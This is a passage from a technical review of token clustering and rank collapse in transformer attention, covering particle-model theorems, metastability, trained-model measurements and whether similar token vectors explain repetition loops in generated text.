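| 1 | 10° | 30° | 150° | 170° |
| 1.5 | 15° | 26° | 154° | 165° |
| 2 | 17° | 23° | 157° | 163° |

After two units of time, the neighbours in each pair have almost met, but the two pairs are still about 140 degrees apart. Each pair puts less than a thousandth of its attention on the other, so at this point they approach by only about 0.06 degrees per unit. They take roughly 225 units to come within 60 degrees and then about five more to merge. With β = 1, two merged pairs starting about 140 degrees apart would come within 60 degrees in about 3.5 units.

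### One cluster in the end

In three or more dimensions, all tokens eventually converge to a single point for any β and almost any starting positions. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) reviews the proof, which grew out of research on synchronisation. The proof relies on an interaction energy proportional to the sum of exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) over all pairs of tokens. Attention moves the tokens so that this energy increases, and the energy is largest when all tokens coincide. Tokens can also stay still in other arrangements, such as two clusters at exactly opposite points, where neither cluster pulls the other sideways. But a slight displacement sets the clusters moving towards each other, and random starting positions lead to such a balance with probability zero.

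*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends the result to the causal mask used in text-generating models. The tokens can also stay in several clusters for a very long time before the final collapse.

The theorem alone puts no limit on how long collapse takes. A rate is easiest to find when every pair of tokens starts with the same similarity ρ. By symmetry all pairs stay equally similar, and the whole system reduces to one equation:

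ρ̇ = 2 · exp(βρ) · (1 − ρ) · ((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (exp(β) + (n − 1) · exp(βρ))

For 32 tokens that start at right angles to one another, ρ initially rises by 0.059 per unit of time at β = 1, by 0.023 at β = 4 and by 0.00025 at β = 9. A larger β slows this initial rise because it sharpens attention, so each token attends mostly to itself. As ρ approaches 1, the gap 1 − ρ shrinks as e^(−2t) regardless of β.

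Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so this equation describes them well. Because it treats all pairs alike, it can't describe separate groups. In simulations with 32 randomly placed tokens, Geshkovski and colleagues found partial grouping when the sphere had few dimensions, while in many dimensions the tokens clustered at close to a single predictable time. If groups form in a model whose vectors have thousands of coordinates, they probably come from structure already in the token vectors.

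### How long several clusters can last

Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts a very long time without being permanent. The two pairs in the four-token example are in such a state. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that it occurs whenever tokens begin in tight, well-separated groups. Let each token have a similarity of at least 1 − ε with the centre of its group, and let α be the highest similarity between tokens of different groups, measured with a small safety margin. The groups then stay apart at least until

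T₂ = (ε/n) · exp((1 − α)β)

and from an earlier time T₁ onwards, the tokens within each group are practically identical. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two groups had merged internally by time 9, and the first tokens left their group at about time 356.

The exponential makes T₂ very large when β is large. With 1,000 tokens, group centres at right angles, β = 30 and ε = 0.001, α is about 0.13 and T₂ is about 240,000 units. For the same numbers, the proof's upper bound on T₁ exceeds 2,500 units, far more than the nine in the simulation, and the paper itself describes the bound as too loose. The proof therefore guarantees that groups persist, but not that they tighten within the depth of a real model. The theorem also needs a large β. For 1,000 tokens in groups centred at right angles, β has to exceed about 24 however tight the groups are. The theorem's conditions can't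 hold for five tokens at β = 4, so the simulation shows behaviour that the proof doesn't cover.

The number of clusters depends on β. In two simulations on the circle, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues saw two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) studies very many tokens that start almost evenly spread. Small irregularities grow into a regular pattern of clusters, and Rigollet gives their number as proportional to √β. The two simulations fit this, but two random draws are little evidence.

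The same three researchers later let β grow slowly with the number of tokens, as some long-context models do. In this moderate-interaction regime, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, found three phases of very different lengths:

- Alignment takes about one unit of time. Tokens hardly influence one another, and each moves towards a subspace that the query, key and value matrices determine.
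- The heat phase takes a time proportional to β. Within the subspace, tokens either gather into clusters or spread out, depending on the matrices.
- Pairing takes a time exponential in β. Clusters merge two at a time, starting with the closest pair. For clusters at right angles and β = 10, the time scale is e¹⁰, about 22,000 units.

Alignment makes tokens alike with little or no exchange of information between them. Repeatedly multiplying different vectors by the same matrix turns them all towards the directions it stretches most. If there is only one such direction, the tokens gather at two opposite points of the sphere. This requires every layer to use the same matrices, which most language models don't do.

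### Normalisation and long texts

The equation above corresponds to the post-norm layout. Rigollet shows that under pre-norm, a token's direction moves at the post-norm speed divided by the length of the token's vector, r, so it turns more slowly as the vector grows.

In the equal-angle case, pre-norm changes the rate of collapse from exponential to polynomial. Nearly aligned tokens all add a vector of length about 1 in nearly the same direction, so r grows roughly in proportion to t. The gap 1 − ρ then shrinks at the relative rate 2/t instead of 2, which makes it proportional to 1/t². Between times 1 and 10, the gap falls by a factor of 100 under pre-norm and about 66 million under post-norm. Wang and colleagues ranked the two layouts the same way using random weights.

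Longer texts push the other way. If all tokens have similarity ρ, a token's own exponential is exp(β(1 − ρ)) times as large as that of any other single token. But there are n − 1 others, and together they win unless β exceeds log n/(1 − ρ). Rigollet writes β = γ log n, which puts the threshold at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). In the limit of very long texts, the similarity between two tokens' attention outputs, before the skip connection adds the old vectors, is

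- 1 if γ is below the threshold,
- 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ) at the threshold,
- ρ if γ is above it.

For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is β ≈ 13.8 for a text of 1,000 tokens and β ≈ 27.6 for a text of a million. If β stays at 13.8 while the text grows to a million tokens, the other tokens together outweigh a token's own contribution by about a thousand to one, and attention becomes a plain average. Several models, including some from the Qwen family, therefore increase their attention scores with the logarithm of text length.

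Above the threshold, a token attends almost only to itself, which makes attention useless, so staying there doesn't fully solve the problem. Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold for random scores requires a spread of only √(log T), because it depends on the highest of many random draws. In Rigollet's version, a token's highest score is always with itself, because the query and key matrices have no effect. Trained matrices can give the highest score to an earlier token, a case this calculation doesn't cover.

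### Different random weights in every layer

Most of these results use the same weights throughout the network. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) instead draws new random query, key and value matrices for each head in each layer. In the case it solves in most detail, the value matrices average to zero, so there is no steady attraction between tokens.

They don't, because all tokens pass through the same random matrices. When attention is perfectly even, every token receives the same random vector at each layer. Adding one vector to all of them makes their directions more alike, as in the calculation by Noci and colleagues. For vectors with many coordinates, the average similarity u then follows

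u̇ = u(1 − u)

and takes 4.4 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. One unit corresponds to H/η² layers, where H is the number of heads, whose outputs the model averages, and η is the factor on the attention output. With one head and η = 0.5, the rise takes about 18 layers, and with eight heads about 140. Whether an untrained network collapses within its actual depth therefore depends heavily on how it combines and scales its heads.

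Sharp attention slows the growth of similarity between tokens. If each token attends to a single, randomly determined token, two tokens pick the same one with probability about 1/n, and similarity grows roughly n times more slowly. Koubbi and colleagues also prove that with very many tokens, a large β and a large dimension d, the similarity of two typical tokens barely changes until a time of order d. But this theorem assumes that the tokens stay smoothly spread over the sphere at all times, which rules out tight clusters. Koubbi and colleagues consider it plausible that a smooth starting distribution would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

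The layers are exactly independent only at initialisation, since training correlates their weights. Koubbi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their results support using models with shared weights to approximate trained transformers. Their proof does not establish this, because it assumes independent layers.

One trained model, ALBERT, matches the shared-weights assumption by design because it uses the same parameters in every layer. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues gave it a paragraph from Wikipedia and found that the similarities between tokens moved towards 1 over its 24 layers, and moved closer to 1 when they ran it for 48. The result comes from a single text and an architecture that suits the theory unusually well.

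### Other matrices and MLPs

The interaction energy is guaranteed to rise, and the tokens to come to rest, only if the product of the query and key matrices is symmetric and equal to the value matrix. Training does not enforce this condition. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, had already shown that the shape the tokens settle into depends on the value matrix.

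*From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) removed the restriction for three tokens on a circle. If the value matrix includes a rotation, three merged tokens keep circling forever. They attract nearby tokens if the matrix's diagonal entries have a positive sum and repel them if the sum is negative, whatever the queries and keys. Other matrices produced what looks like chaos in simulations. In a 60-token system built from such three-token groups, small differences grew in at least 26 independent directions. So tokens that never settle may still collapse, as in the circling case, or may stay apart indefinitely, and knowing that the weights are shared and unchanging is not enough to tell which will happen.

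MLPs don't reliably prevent clustering either. In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) add MLPs with new random weights at every layer. Within each layer, all tokens pass through the same MLP, and for some activation functions this shared randomness draws them together if it is strong enough relative to attention. The effect depends on the activation function and weights, since Giorlandino and Goldt found that tanh MLPs in the chaotic phase kept tokens distinct.

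*Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) keeps one fixed MLP and also considers attention that repels similar tokens. Repulsion alone favours an even spread over the sphere, but with the MLP the resting states generically consist of separate points. On the circle with a large β, no tight cluster in a stable state can hold more than about 57% of the tokens, so in this case the MLP creates clusters without causing complete collapse. However, the MLP's weights must satisfy a symmetry condition and are untrained. A trained MLP could separate exactly the tokens that the model must tell apart for its task.

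### Where a real model would stop

Eventual convergence matters little for a network with a few dozen layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the usual depth as 6 to about 100 layers and argues that concepts defined for infinite time need finite-time versions.

If attention's output is added at full strength, a post-norm layer corresponds to about one unit of time. After 36 layers, the four tokens in the example would have merged into two pairs, and the pairs would be only about two degrees closer to each other than when they formed. Pre-norm layers cover less time. Wang and colleagues count about 4.5 units across 48 of them, which is enough to bring the neighbours within half a degree of each other but far too little to merge the pairs. In both cases the network stops in the metastable period. At β = 1, the same 4.5 units would have brought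 most of the tokens' directions close together.

The particle model supports the idea that real networks stop at several clusters, but only if attention is sharp and its matrices behave like the idealised ones. Each trained layer has its own matrices and several heads, and no single β describes them all.

### Clusters and the next token

Geshkovski and colleagues interpret the final distribution of tokens on the sphere as encoding a language model's next-token probabilities, so a few clusters indicate a few possible continuations. Complete collapse into one cluster would then leave "no room for diversity or randomness", contrary to what models do in practice. They propose that metastability resolves this apparent paradox. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* likewise treats several long-lived clusters as desirable, because practitioners associate a single cluster with a loss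 of expressive power.

This interpretation doesn't fit GPT-type models, which compute next-token probabilities from the last position's vector alone. That vector can spread probability over thousands of words whether or not the other tokens have clustered with it on the sphere. The paradox arises only if one equates token positions on the sphere with word probabilities.

If the final vectors of a text fall into k tight clusters, greedy decoding can choose at most k different next tokens across all its positions. Two clusters could support at most an alternation such as "yes no yes no", and a loop over a phrase of five different words needs at least five clusters. The particle model allows such loops but doesn't explain them, because the order in which the language model visits the clusters depends on its output weights and the tokens it has already written, and the particle equation contains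 neither.

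## Whether trained models collapse, and whether similar vectors cause repetition

Rank collapse can explain repetition loops only if some of it remains after training. Most of the theorems so far assume random or idealised weights, and training changes every weight. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) compared trained models with copies that had random layers by passing the same documents through both.

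### Where token vectors end up after training

The 96 documents were long extracts from books, scientific papers and government reports. Song and colleagues examined the residual stream after every layer except the last and described each document at each layer by two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the difference between the document's average token vector and the average over the other 95 documents. C is the covariance matrix of the document's token vectors, which describes how far and in which directions they vary around their average. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The document dimension, d_C, measures how many directions the variation is spread across. If the token vectors vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d_C is 10. The distinguishability, u, is large when a document's token vectors are close together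 and far from those of other documents.

The two numbers also give E = u/(√d_C + u), which is roughly the average cosine similarity between two tokens of the same document after subtracting the average vector of the other documents. Under rank collapse, u grows without limit and E approaches 1. At the opposite extreme, which Song and colleagues call noise, tokens scatter in many directions and documents become hard to tell apart, so u is small and d_C is large.

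Of 156 untrained networks, 58 moved towards collapse and 90 towards noise. Small random weights mostly led to collapse and large ones to noise. The default size of 0.02 is in the range where the outcome switches, so architectures that used it ended up far apart. Few of them reached either extreme. Movement slowed with depth, and by extrapolation, doubling the number of layers would shift a typical network by only another factor of 1.5.

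The eight trained models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite families and had 28 to 48 layers. All entered the same small region, typically within the first ninth of their depth, and stayed there. At the centre of this region u is 1.08 and d_C is 117, which gives a similarity of about 0.09. Song and colleagues drew the region's boundary from these same models, so we would expect the models to lie inside it, but the method didn't guarantee that they would agree so closely. They typically differ from their common centre by a factor of only 1.2, compared with about 24 for untrained networks with the default weights.

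Seven of the eight are base models. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, is post-trained and fell in the same region as the others. This result gives no sign that post-training causes rank collapse, but without the model's base version for comparison, it can't show how post-training changes token vectors.

Song and colleagues also followed one model, Pythia-1.4B, through its 143,000 training steps. Before training, 89% of its measurements lay inside the region, but its vectors were still moving steadily in one direction from layer to layer, so they were only passing through. At step 256, almost none of the measurements from its deeper layers were inside the region, and at step 512 the large majority were. Song and colleagues interpret this change as a phase transition, although the evidence is a single training run with no saved model between those two steps. The model's position at initialisation poorly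 predicted its position a few hundred steps later.

Two features of the method limit what we can conclude about loops from these results. People wrote all the documents, so the measurements don't show what happens to the vectors while a model is repeating itself. Subtracting the average of the other documents also removes any direction that all texts share, so the vectors for every token of every text could point in nearly the same direction and the measured similarity could still be 0.09.

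### Why trained weights need not collapse

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, show how weights alone can decide the outcome. They reduce a layer to attention plus its skip connection and use the same attention pattern and weights in every layer. Let λ_A be an eigenvalue of the attention matrix and λ_H an eigenvalue of the combined value and output matrices. Each layer then multiplies the corresponding part of the token vectors by

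1 + λ_H · λ_A

The pattern in which all tokens are identical has λ_A = 1, the largest possible value. Suppose a pattern that distinguishes the tokens has λ_A = 0.2. If λ_H is 0.5, the shared pattern grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer and the distinguishing pattern by 1.1, so after ten layers the ratio of shared to distinguishing has grown by a factor of 22. If λ_H is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and after ten layers the ratio has shifted the other way by a factor of about 360. Negative values of λ_H therefore protect the differences between tokens. With infinitely many layers, the vectors would usually still end up on a single line, but some would point in one direction and some in the other.

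Trained models did not all become smoother with depth. Several image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, did, but a small classifier trained on another image set became less smooth, and a BERT model alternated between the two. None of these models generates text. Forcing the eigenvalues to be negative clearly reduced similarity in the small classifier but had little effect on cosine similarity in an ImageNet model. The analysis leaves out normalisation and MLPs, and Dovonon and colleagues found that negative normalisation weights can reverse the expected effect.

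Models that generate text have another way to limit mixing, the attention sink, which is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention but contributes little content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

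We can use the random-weight calculation by Noci and colleagues to estimate roughly how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of attention goes to a first token whose value vector is zero, and the rest is spread evenly. The attention output shrinks to a fifth, equivalent to α = 0.2, so the dot product between tokens grows by 4% per layer instead of doubling. After ten layers, a starting similarity of 0.1 rises to 0.14 rather than 0.99.

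Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector was the shortest in the text and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. They also changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of a text. Gemma may also behave oddly without a token it normally receives, so this test alone doesn't isolate the effect of mixing between tokens.

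Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Their measurements on the Llama 3.1 family and on models they trained themselves matched this prediction. In the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of attention heads form strong sinks. This is good evidence that over-mixing is a real problem during training, and that models learn to reduce it.

A third account concerns the MLPs. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds random noise to a particle model like the ones in the previous section and trains the MLP in each layer while the attention weights stay fixed. Training minimises the error at the last layer plus a penalty on large MLP weights. Working against attention in every layer would add a large penalty. In the solution that minimises the total, attention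 gathers the tokens into a cluster in the early layers, they stay clustered through the middle of the network, and the MLPs push them out of the cluster just before the end, where this reduces the error.

The proof covers the first gradient step and the best possible solution. A single step produces some escape near the last layers. The errors the theory covers depend only on the overall distribution of final vectors. An example is the error in predicting which words a text contains, regardless of their order. Predicting the next token also requires tracking which vector belongs to which position.

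Song and colleagues saw no such late escape, since their trained models reached their final region early and stayed there. But in Isobe and colleagues' model, the attention weights determine where the cluster sits, so its position is much the same for every text, and subtracting the average of the other documents would hide it.

### When similarity does harm, and when it helps

The clearest recent case of harmful similarity appears when models read texts longer than those they trained on. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, trained a 109-million-parameter model on texts of about a thousand tokens. The model had to find a relevant passage that shared no words with the question. Its accuracy was 99.2% at twice the training length, 80.4% at four times and 23.8% at eight times. Over the same range, the stable rank of the token vectors fell and their average cosine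 similarity approached one.

Tao and colleagues then added a fixed moving average of earlier tokens to each layer, over a window that doubles from one layer to the next. Accuracy at eight times the training length rose to 83.2%, and the vectors stayed more distinct. More averaging can help because local averages differ from place to place, whereas an average over the whole text is nearly the same everywhere. The comparison doesn't prove that similarity caused the errors, because the moving average also gives information a new route across long distances, which could improve accuracy by itself. Tao and colleagues measured wrong answers but did not check for repetition.

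Whether a model appears collapsed depends on the measure. In the same paper, an ordinary Llama model with a billion parameters had an average stable rank of only 1.40, which looks close to collapse, but an average cosine similarity of 0.21, which doesn't. This is probably because a few tokens, such as attention sinks, have extremely long vectors that dominate the stable rank, while most pairs of tokens still point in different directions. Tao and colleagues also classify sinks as a form of collapse, because an attention matrix has a rank close to one when every row puts nearly all its weight on the first token. That is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' account if the first token's value vector is close to zero, since the skip connection then carries the tokens through almost unchanged.

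Some similarity is useful. Song and colleagues found that when similarity within a document was higher, a simple classifier could more accurately identify the document from a single token. Representing what tokens on the same topic have in common may help the model.

*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) reports that smoother vectors go with better predictions. Zhang and Papyan replaced attention heads with ones that output the difference between a token's own value and the usual weighted average, which lets the trained weights shrink or enlarge differences directly. In a language model with 1.45 billion parameters, replacing every head lowered the prediction error from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte. In models with these heads, fewer directions captured 99% of the variation within a text.

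With the extra smoothing, vectors followed by the same next token moved closer together relative to the rest. Zhang and Papyan don't expect a language model to collapse completely within a text, because different positions usually require different next tokens. But in an image classifier, every patch of a picture has the same correct label, and there their change strongly increased similarity and improved accuracy. Unlike a language model, a classifier can merge its tokens without losing much accuracy, which may be why Dovonon and colleagues found smoothing in ImageNet models.

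### Looped models

Some recent models run the same group of layers several times before producing a token, which adds computation without adding weights. Their internal vectors often stop changing from one pass to the next, which is easy to confuse with rank collapse. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models on school mathematics problems and compared each layer's output on earlier passes with its output on the 128th. Each layer's output quickly approached its own fixed state in Huginn-0125, Parcae and a converted Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro.

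Here, a single token's vector becomes similar from one pass to the next, but different tokens can settle at different vectors. Suppose each pass halves a token's number and then adds its original input. A token with input 1 settles at 2 and a token with input 3 settles at 6, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 4. All three models that settled feed the original input back in on every pass, and Ouro doesn't. In the converted Llama, the factor corresponding to the halving is 0.48.

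Without the repeated input, halving would take both tokens to zero. ALBERT also reuses its layers but doesn't add the input again, and in the test by Geshkovski and colleagues, its tokens became more alike the longer it ran. Fixed states in a looped model are therefore not evidence of rank collapse. They are not repetition loops either, since the model can reach a fixed state before it has written a word.

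### What identical vectors would do to text

A fully collapsed model gives the same next-token probabilities at every position, so greedy decoding repeats one token forever and sampling produces words in random order. The sampled text wouldn't be very repetitive. If the most likely token has a probability of 5%, the chance of sampling it ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion.

A loop over a whole phrase requires vectors that differ between positions, and a simple inequality gives the minimum distance between them. Let h_t be the final vector at position t and w_a the output weights for token a. The token's score at that position is then the dot product w_a · h_t.

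Suppose token a beats token b by a margin of m_s at position s, and b beats a by m_t at position t. Then

|h_s − h_t| ≥ (m_s + m_t) / |w_a − w_b|

The more confident the two predictions are, the further apart the vectors must be, for given output weights.

The inequality limits distance but not cosine similarity, which can be very high. For example, the vectors (6.2, 1) and (6.2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the output weights for two tokens are (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5), the first vector makes the first token 20 times as likely as the second, and the second vector reverses that ratio. The shared value of 6.2 has no effect on the ratio. A normalisation step before the output would shrink the small difference between the vectors, but larger output weights can make up for it.

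Partial collapse could still have a milder effect on the text. A component that all positions share changes a given token's score by the same amount everywhere in the text. If the differences between positions shrink, for example because the text is very long, the context has less influence relative to these constant changes. Halving the difference in the example reduces the odds from 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. Tokens whose scores get a large constant increase, probably common words, would then rank first at more positions. This could produce dull text or loops over one or two words, but it makes a long, well-formed loop harder to sustain.

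In representational collapse, the last token's vector becomes nearly the same for two different sequences. Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse but that the reverse doesn't hold, so a model may fail to distinguish two long texts even when its other tokens' vectors remain distinct.

A loop over a whole sentence requires more selective similarity between vectors. The vector of the third word in one copy must be similar to that of the third word in the next copy, because both lead to the same fourth word, but it must differ from the vector of the fourth word. Most of the theory predicts the average similarity over all pairs of tokens, which mixes these two cases.

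### Crowded vectors in GPT-2

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) make the most direct claim that similar vectors cause repetition, in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*. At GPT-2's output layer, they found cosine similarities above 0.95 between the token vectors within a sentence. They argue that this crowding around one direction, called anisotropy, can "naturally cause the model to generate repetitive tokens at different steps".

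The idea that similar vectors cause repetition has some support. Almost identical vectors give almost identical scores, unless the output weights magnify the difference. Greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable, have no randomness that could break a pattern once it starts. Su and colleagues also provide experimental evidence. When they changed the vectors and the decoding method, repetition fell to the level of human text.

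They first trained the smallest GPT-2 further on Wikipedia articles with an added penalty for every pair of tokens whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. This spread out the vectors at the output layer and slightly improved the model's predictions. They then generated text with a new method, contrastive search. It takes the eight most likely next tokens, and gives each candidate v the score

0.4 · p(v) − 0.6 · s(v)

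where p(v) is the candidate's probability and s(v) is the highest cosine similarity between its vector and that of any earlier token. The candidate with the highest score wins.

Suppose one candidate token has a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier token, and another has a probability of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.5. Their scores are −0.37 and −0.22, so contrastive search picks the second, even though it is less likely. If crowding raises the similarities to 0.97 and 0.95, the scores become −0.38 and −0.49, and it picks the first. In a crowded model every candidate gets nearly the same penalty, so contrastive search behaves almost like greedy decoding.

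The results let us separate the effect of the vectors from the effect of the decoding method. The table shows the percentage of two-token sequences that repeat earlier ones in the same output. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens, which here together make up 95% of the probability. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of unwanted repeats.

| Training | Greedy | Beam search | Nucleus sampling | Contrastive search |
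|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2 | 71.9 | 4.5 | 44.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Contrastive | 67.4 | 70.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

With greedy decoding, spreading out the vectors through contrastive training lowered repetition only from 69.2% to 67.4%, compared with 3.9% in human-written text. If crowding were the main cause of the loops, repetition should have fallen much further. Unlikelihood training lowered it to 24.1%, although it spread the vectors less than contrastive training did. The ordinary model also repeated itself very little under nucleus sampling, even though its vectors were as crowded as before.

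Contrastive search needs well-separated vectors to work. But it penalises candidates that resemble earlier tokens, so it would reduce repetition whatever the cause. Its success shows that spread-out vectors make repeats easier to detect and avoid, but not why the model favoured repeats.

Su and colleagues also plotted the similarities between all pairs of tokens for one prompt about a video game. After contrastive training, the prompt's tokens were well separated, yet beam search still produced a loop about the graphics being "too simplistic". High similarities appeared where the generated text repeated itself. Copies of the same words in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so this similarity can result from the loop as well as help sustain it.

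Two of the same researchers, Su and Collier (2022), later found that the crowding was much less common than they had thought. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, they measured 38 models in 16 languages, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters. They define isotropy as one minus the average cosine similarity between a text's token vectors. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 scored 0.25 or less, and earlier work on anisotropy in text-generating models had concentrated on the small one. All the models in their multilingual comparison scored above 0.5. Su and Collier don't know why these two GPT-2 models differ from the rest.

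In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot found crowding in models that read single characters and in models for speech and images, and concluded that the transformer architecture itself causes it. If they are right, crowding is too widespread to explain why one language model loops and another doesn't, whereas Su and Collier's view would make it too rare to explain loops in general.

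In Su and Collier's tests, GPT-2-large loops even though its vectors are isotropic, meaning not crowded together, by their measure. They gave it the openings of web pages and scored the continuations for diversity by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences. Greedy decoding scored 5.4%, beam search 4.0% and nucleus sampling 93.6%. A score of 5.4% corresponds to about 62% repeated sequences if the share is the same at all three lengths. Given the words "Kobe Bryant is", beam search produced a grammatical sentence about his being both great and polarising, then repeated it almost word for word until the text ended.

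## What happens when the context itself repeats

GPT-2-large falls into loops even though its token vectors are well separated, so a loop can start without a general crowding of the vectors. Once a loop has started, however, the context consists largely of repeated text, and the theory makes much more specific predictions about such contexts. The simplest case is a single token repeated many times after a short prefix, such as an instruction followed by a thousand copies of "poem".

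### Why copies drown out a prefix

In softmax attention, enough low-scoring tokens can outweigh a few high-scoring ones. Suppose every score lies between −M and M, and n copies follow a prefix of k tokens. The prefix gets the most weight if all its tokens score M and all the copies score −M. Its total weight is then

k·e^M / (k·e^M + n·e^(−M)) = k·e^(2M) / (k·e^(2M) + n)

With k = 20 and M = 2, this upper limit is 0.52 for 1,000 copies, 0.10 for 10,000 and 0.011 for 100,000. If all tokens scored the same, the prefix's share of the weight would be 0.02 after 1,000 copies.

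Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved the general result behind this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Among n tokens, no single token's weight can exceed e^δ/n, where δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. They also proved that for a model with a finite vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention, δ has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the text. In one experiment, they trained a small attention model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but the weight spread out as the sets grew.

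The number of copies needed depends heavily on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B, so M = 2, a spread of 4, is somewhat low. At 5.69, the limit on the attention weight of a 20-token prefix is 0.86 after 1,000 copies and still 0.06 after 100,000. The largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.74. At that spread, the bound guarantees the copies half the weight only after about three quadrillion of them, so it is useless for any text a model could read.

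The argument also assumes that scores don't grow with the text. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists four methods that break this assumption by multiplying the scores by log n or its square. Suppose this gives each prefix token an advantage of c·log n over each copy. After n copies, a prefix of k tokens then has weight k·n^c / (k·n^c + n). With c = 1, a 20-token prefix keeps 95% of the weight at any length, but with c = 0.5 its weight falls to 6% at 100,000 copies. Whether the prefix disappears in such models therefore depends on the value of c that training produces.

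The beginning of a long ordinary text loses weight in the same way, so nothing so far is specific to repetition. But copies of one token all contribute the same value vector, while the tokens of an ordinary text have different value vectors, whose average still carries information about what the text contains.

### A repeated token and the same token alone

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that as the number of copies of a token grows, the vector of the last copy converges to the vector the token would have if it were the entire input, without even the special token that normally marks the start of a text.

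In the first layer the reason is simple. A token that stands alone can attend only to itself, so it receives its own value vector, v. The last of n copies gives some weight w to the prefix and the remaining 1 − w to copies, all of which have the value v. It therefore receives

(1 − w)·v + w·(average value of the prefix)

which differs from v by at most 2rw, where r is the length of the longest value vector. Since w shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so does the difference. The skip connection adds the same starting vector in both cases, and the MLP can enlarge the remaining difference only by a limited factor.

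Deeper layers are harder to analyze because the prefix still affects the early copies, so they differ from the late ones. The published proof ignores this difference by treating the last token as each layer's only input. Its conclusion still holds, however. If the difference at the j-th copy is proportional to 1/j, the average difference over n copies shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, and each further layer adds at most another factor of log n.

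Unlike most results on rank collapse, this theorem holds for trained weights. It requires only that the scores have a fixed limit and that positional information affects queries and keys but not values. The rotary encodings in many current models meet the second condition because they rotate only the queries and keys, by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Yona and colleagues checked the convergence in Llama 2 by placing 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" after a prefix. The output of the first attention layer moved close to its output for the single word. They didn't make the same comparison for the last layer, from which the model computes its predictions.

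### One copy more or less

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared two texts that are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more. If information about position fades with distance, the final vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, an effect called representational collapse.

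Suppose attention weights every token equally and a text consists of one 0 followed by 300 ones. The average of the digits is 300/301, or about 0.99668. One more 1 raises it to 0.99669. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has no values between 0.9961 and 1, so both averages round to the same number. If this happened to every number in the final vector, a model asked to count the ones would give the same answer for both texts, and at least one answer would be wrong.

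In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues compared the last-layer vectors for a string of ones with those for the same string plus another 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the smallest the number format can represent. Random digits delayed this convergence, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. These measurements come from the last layer of a trained model, so they are stronger evidence than a match in the first layer.

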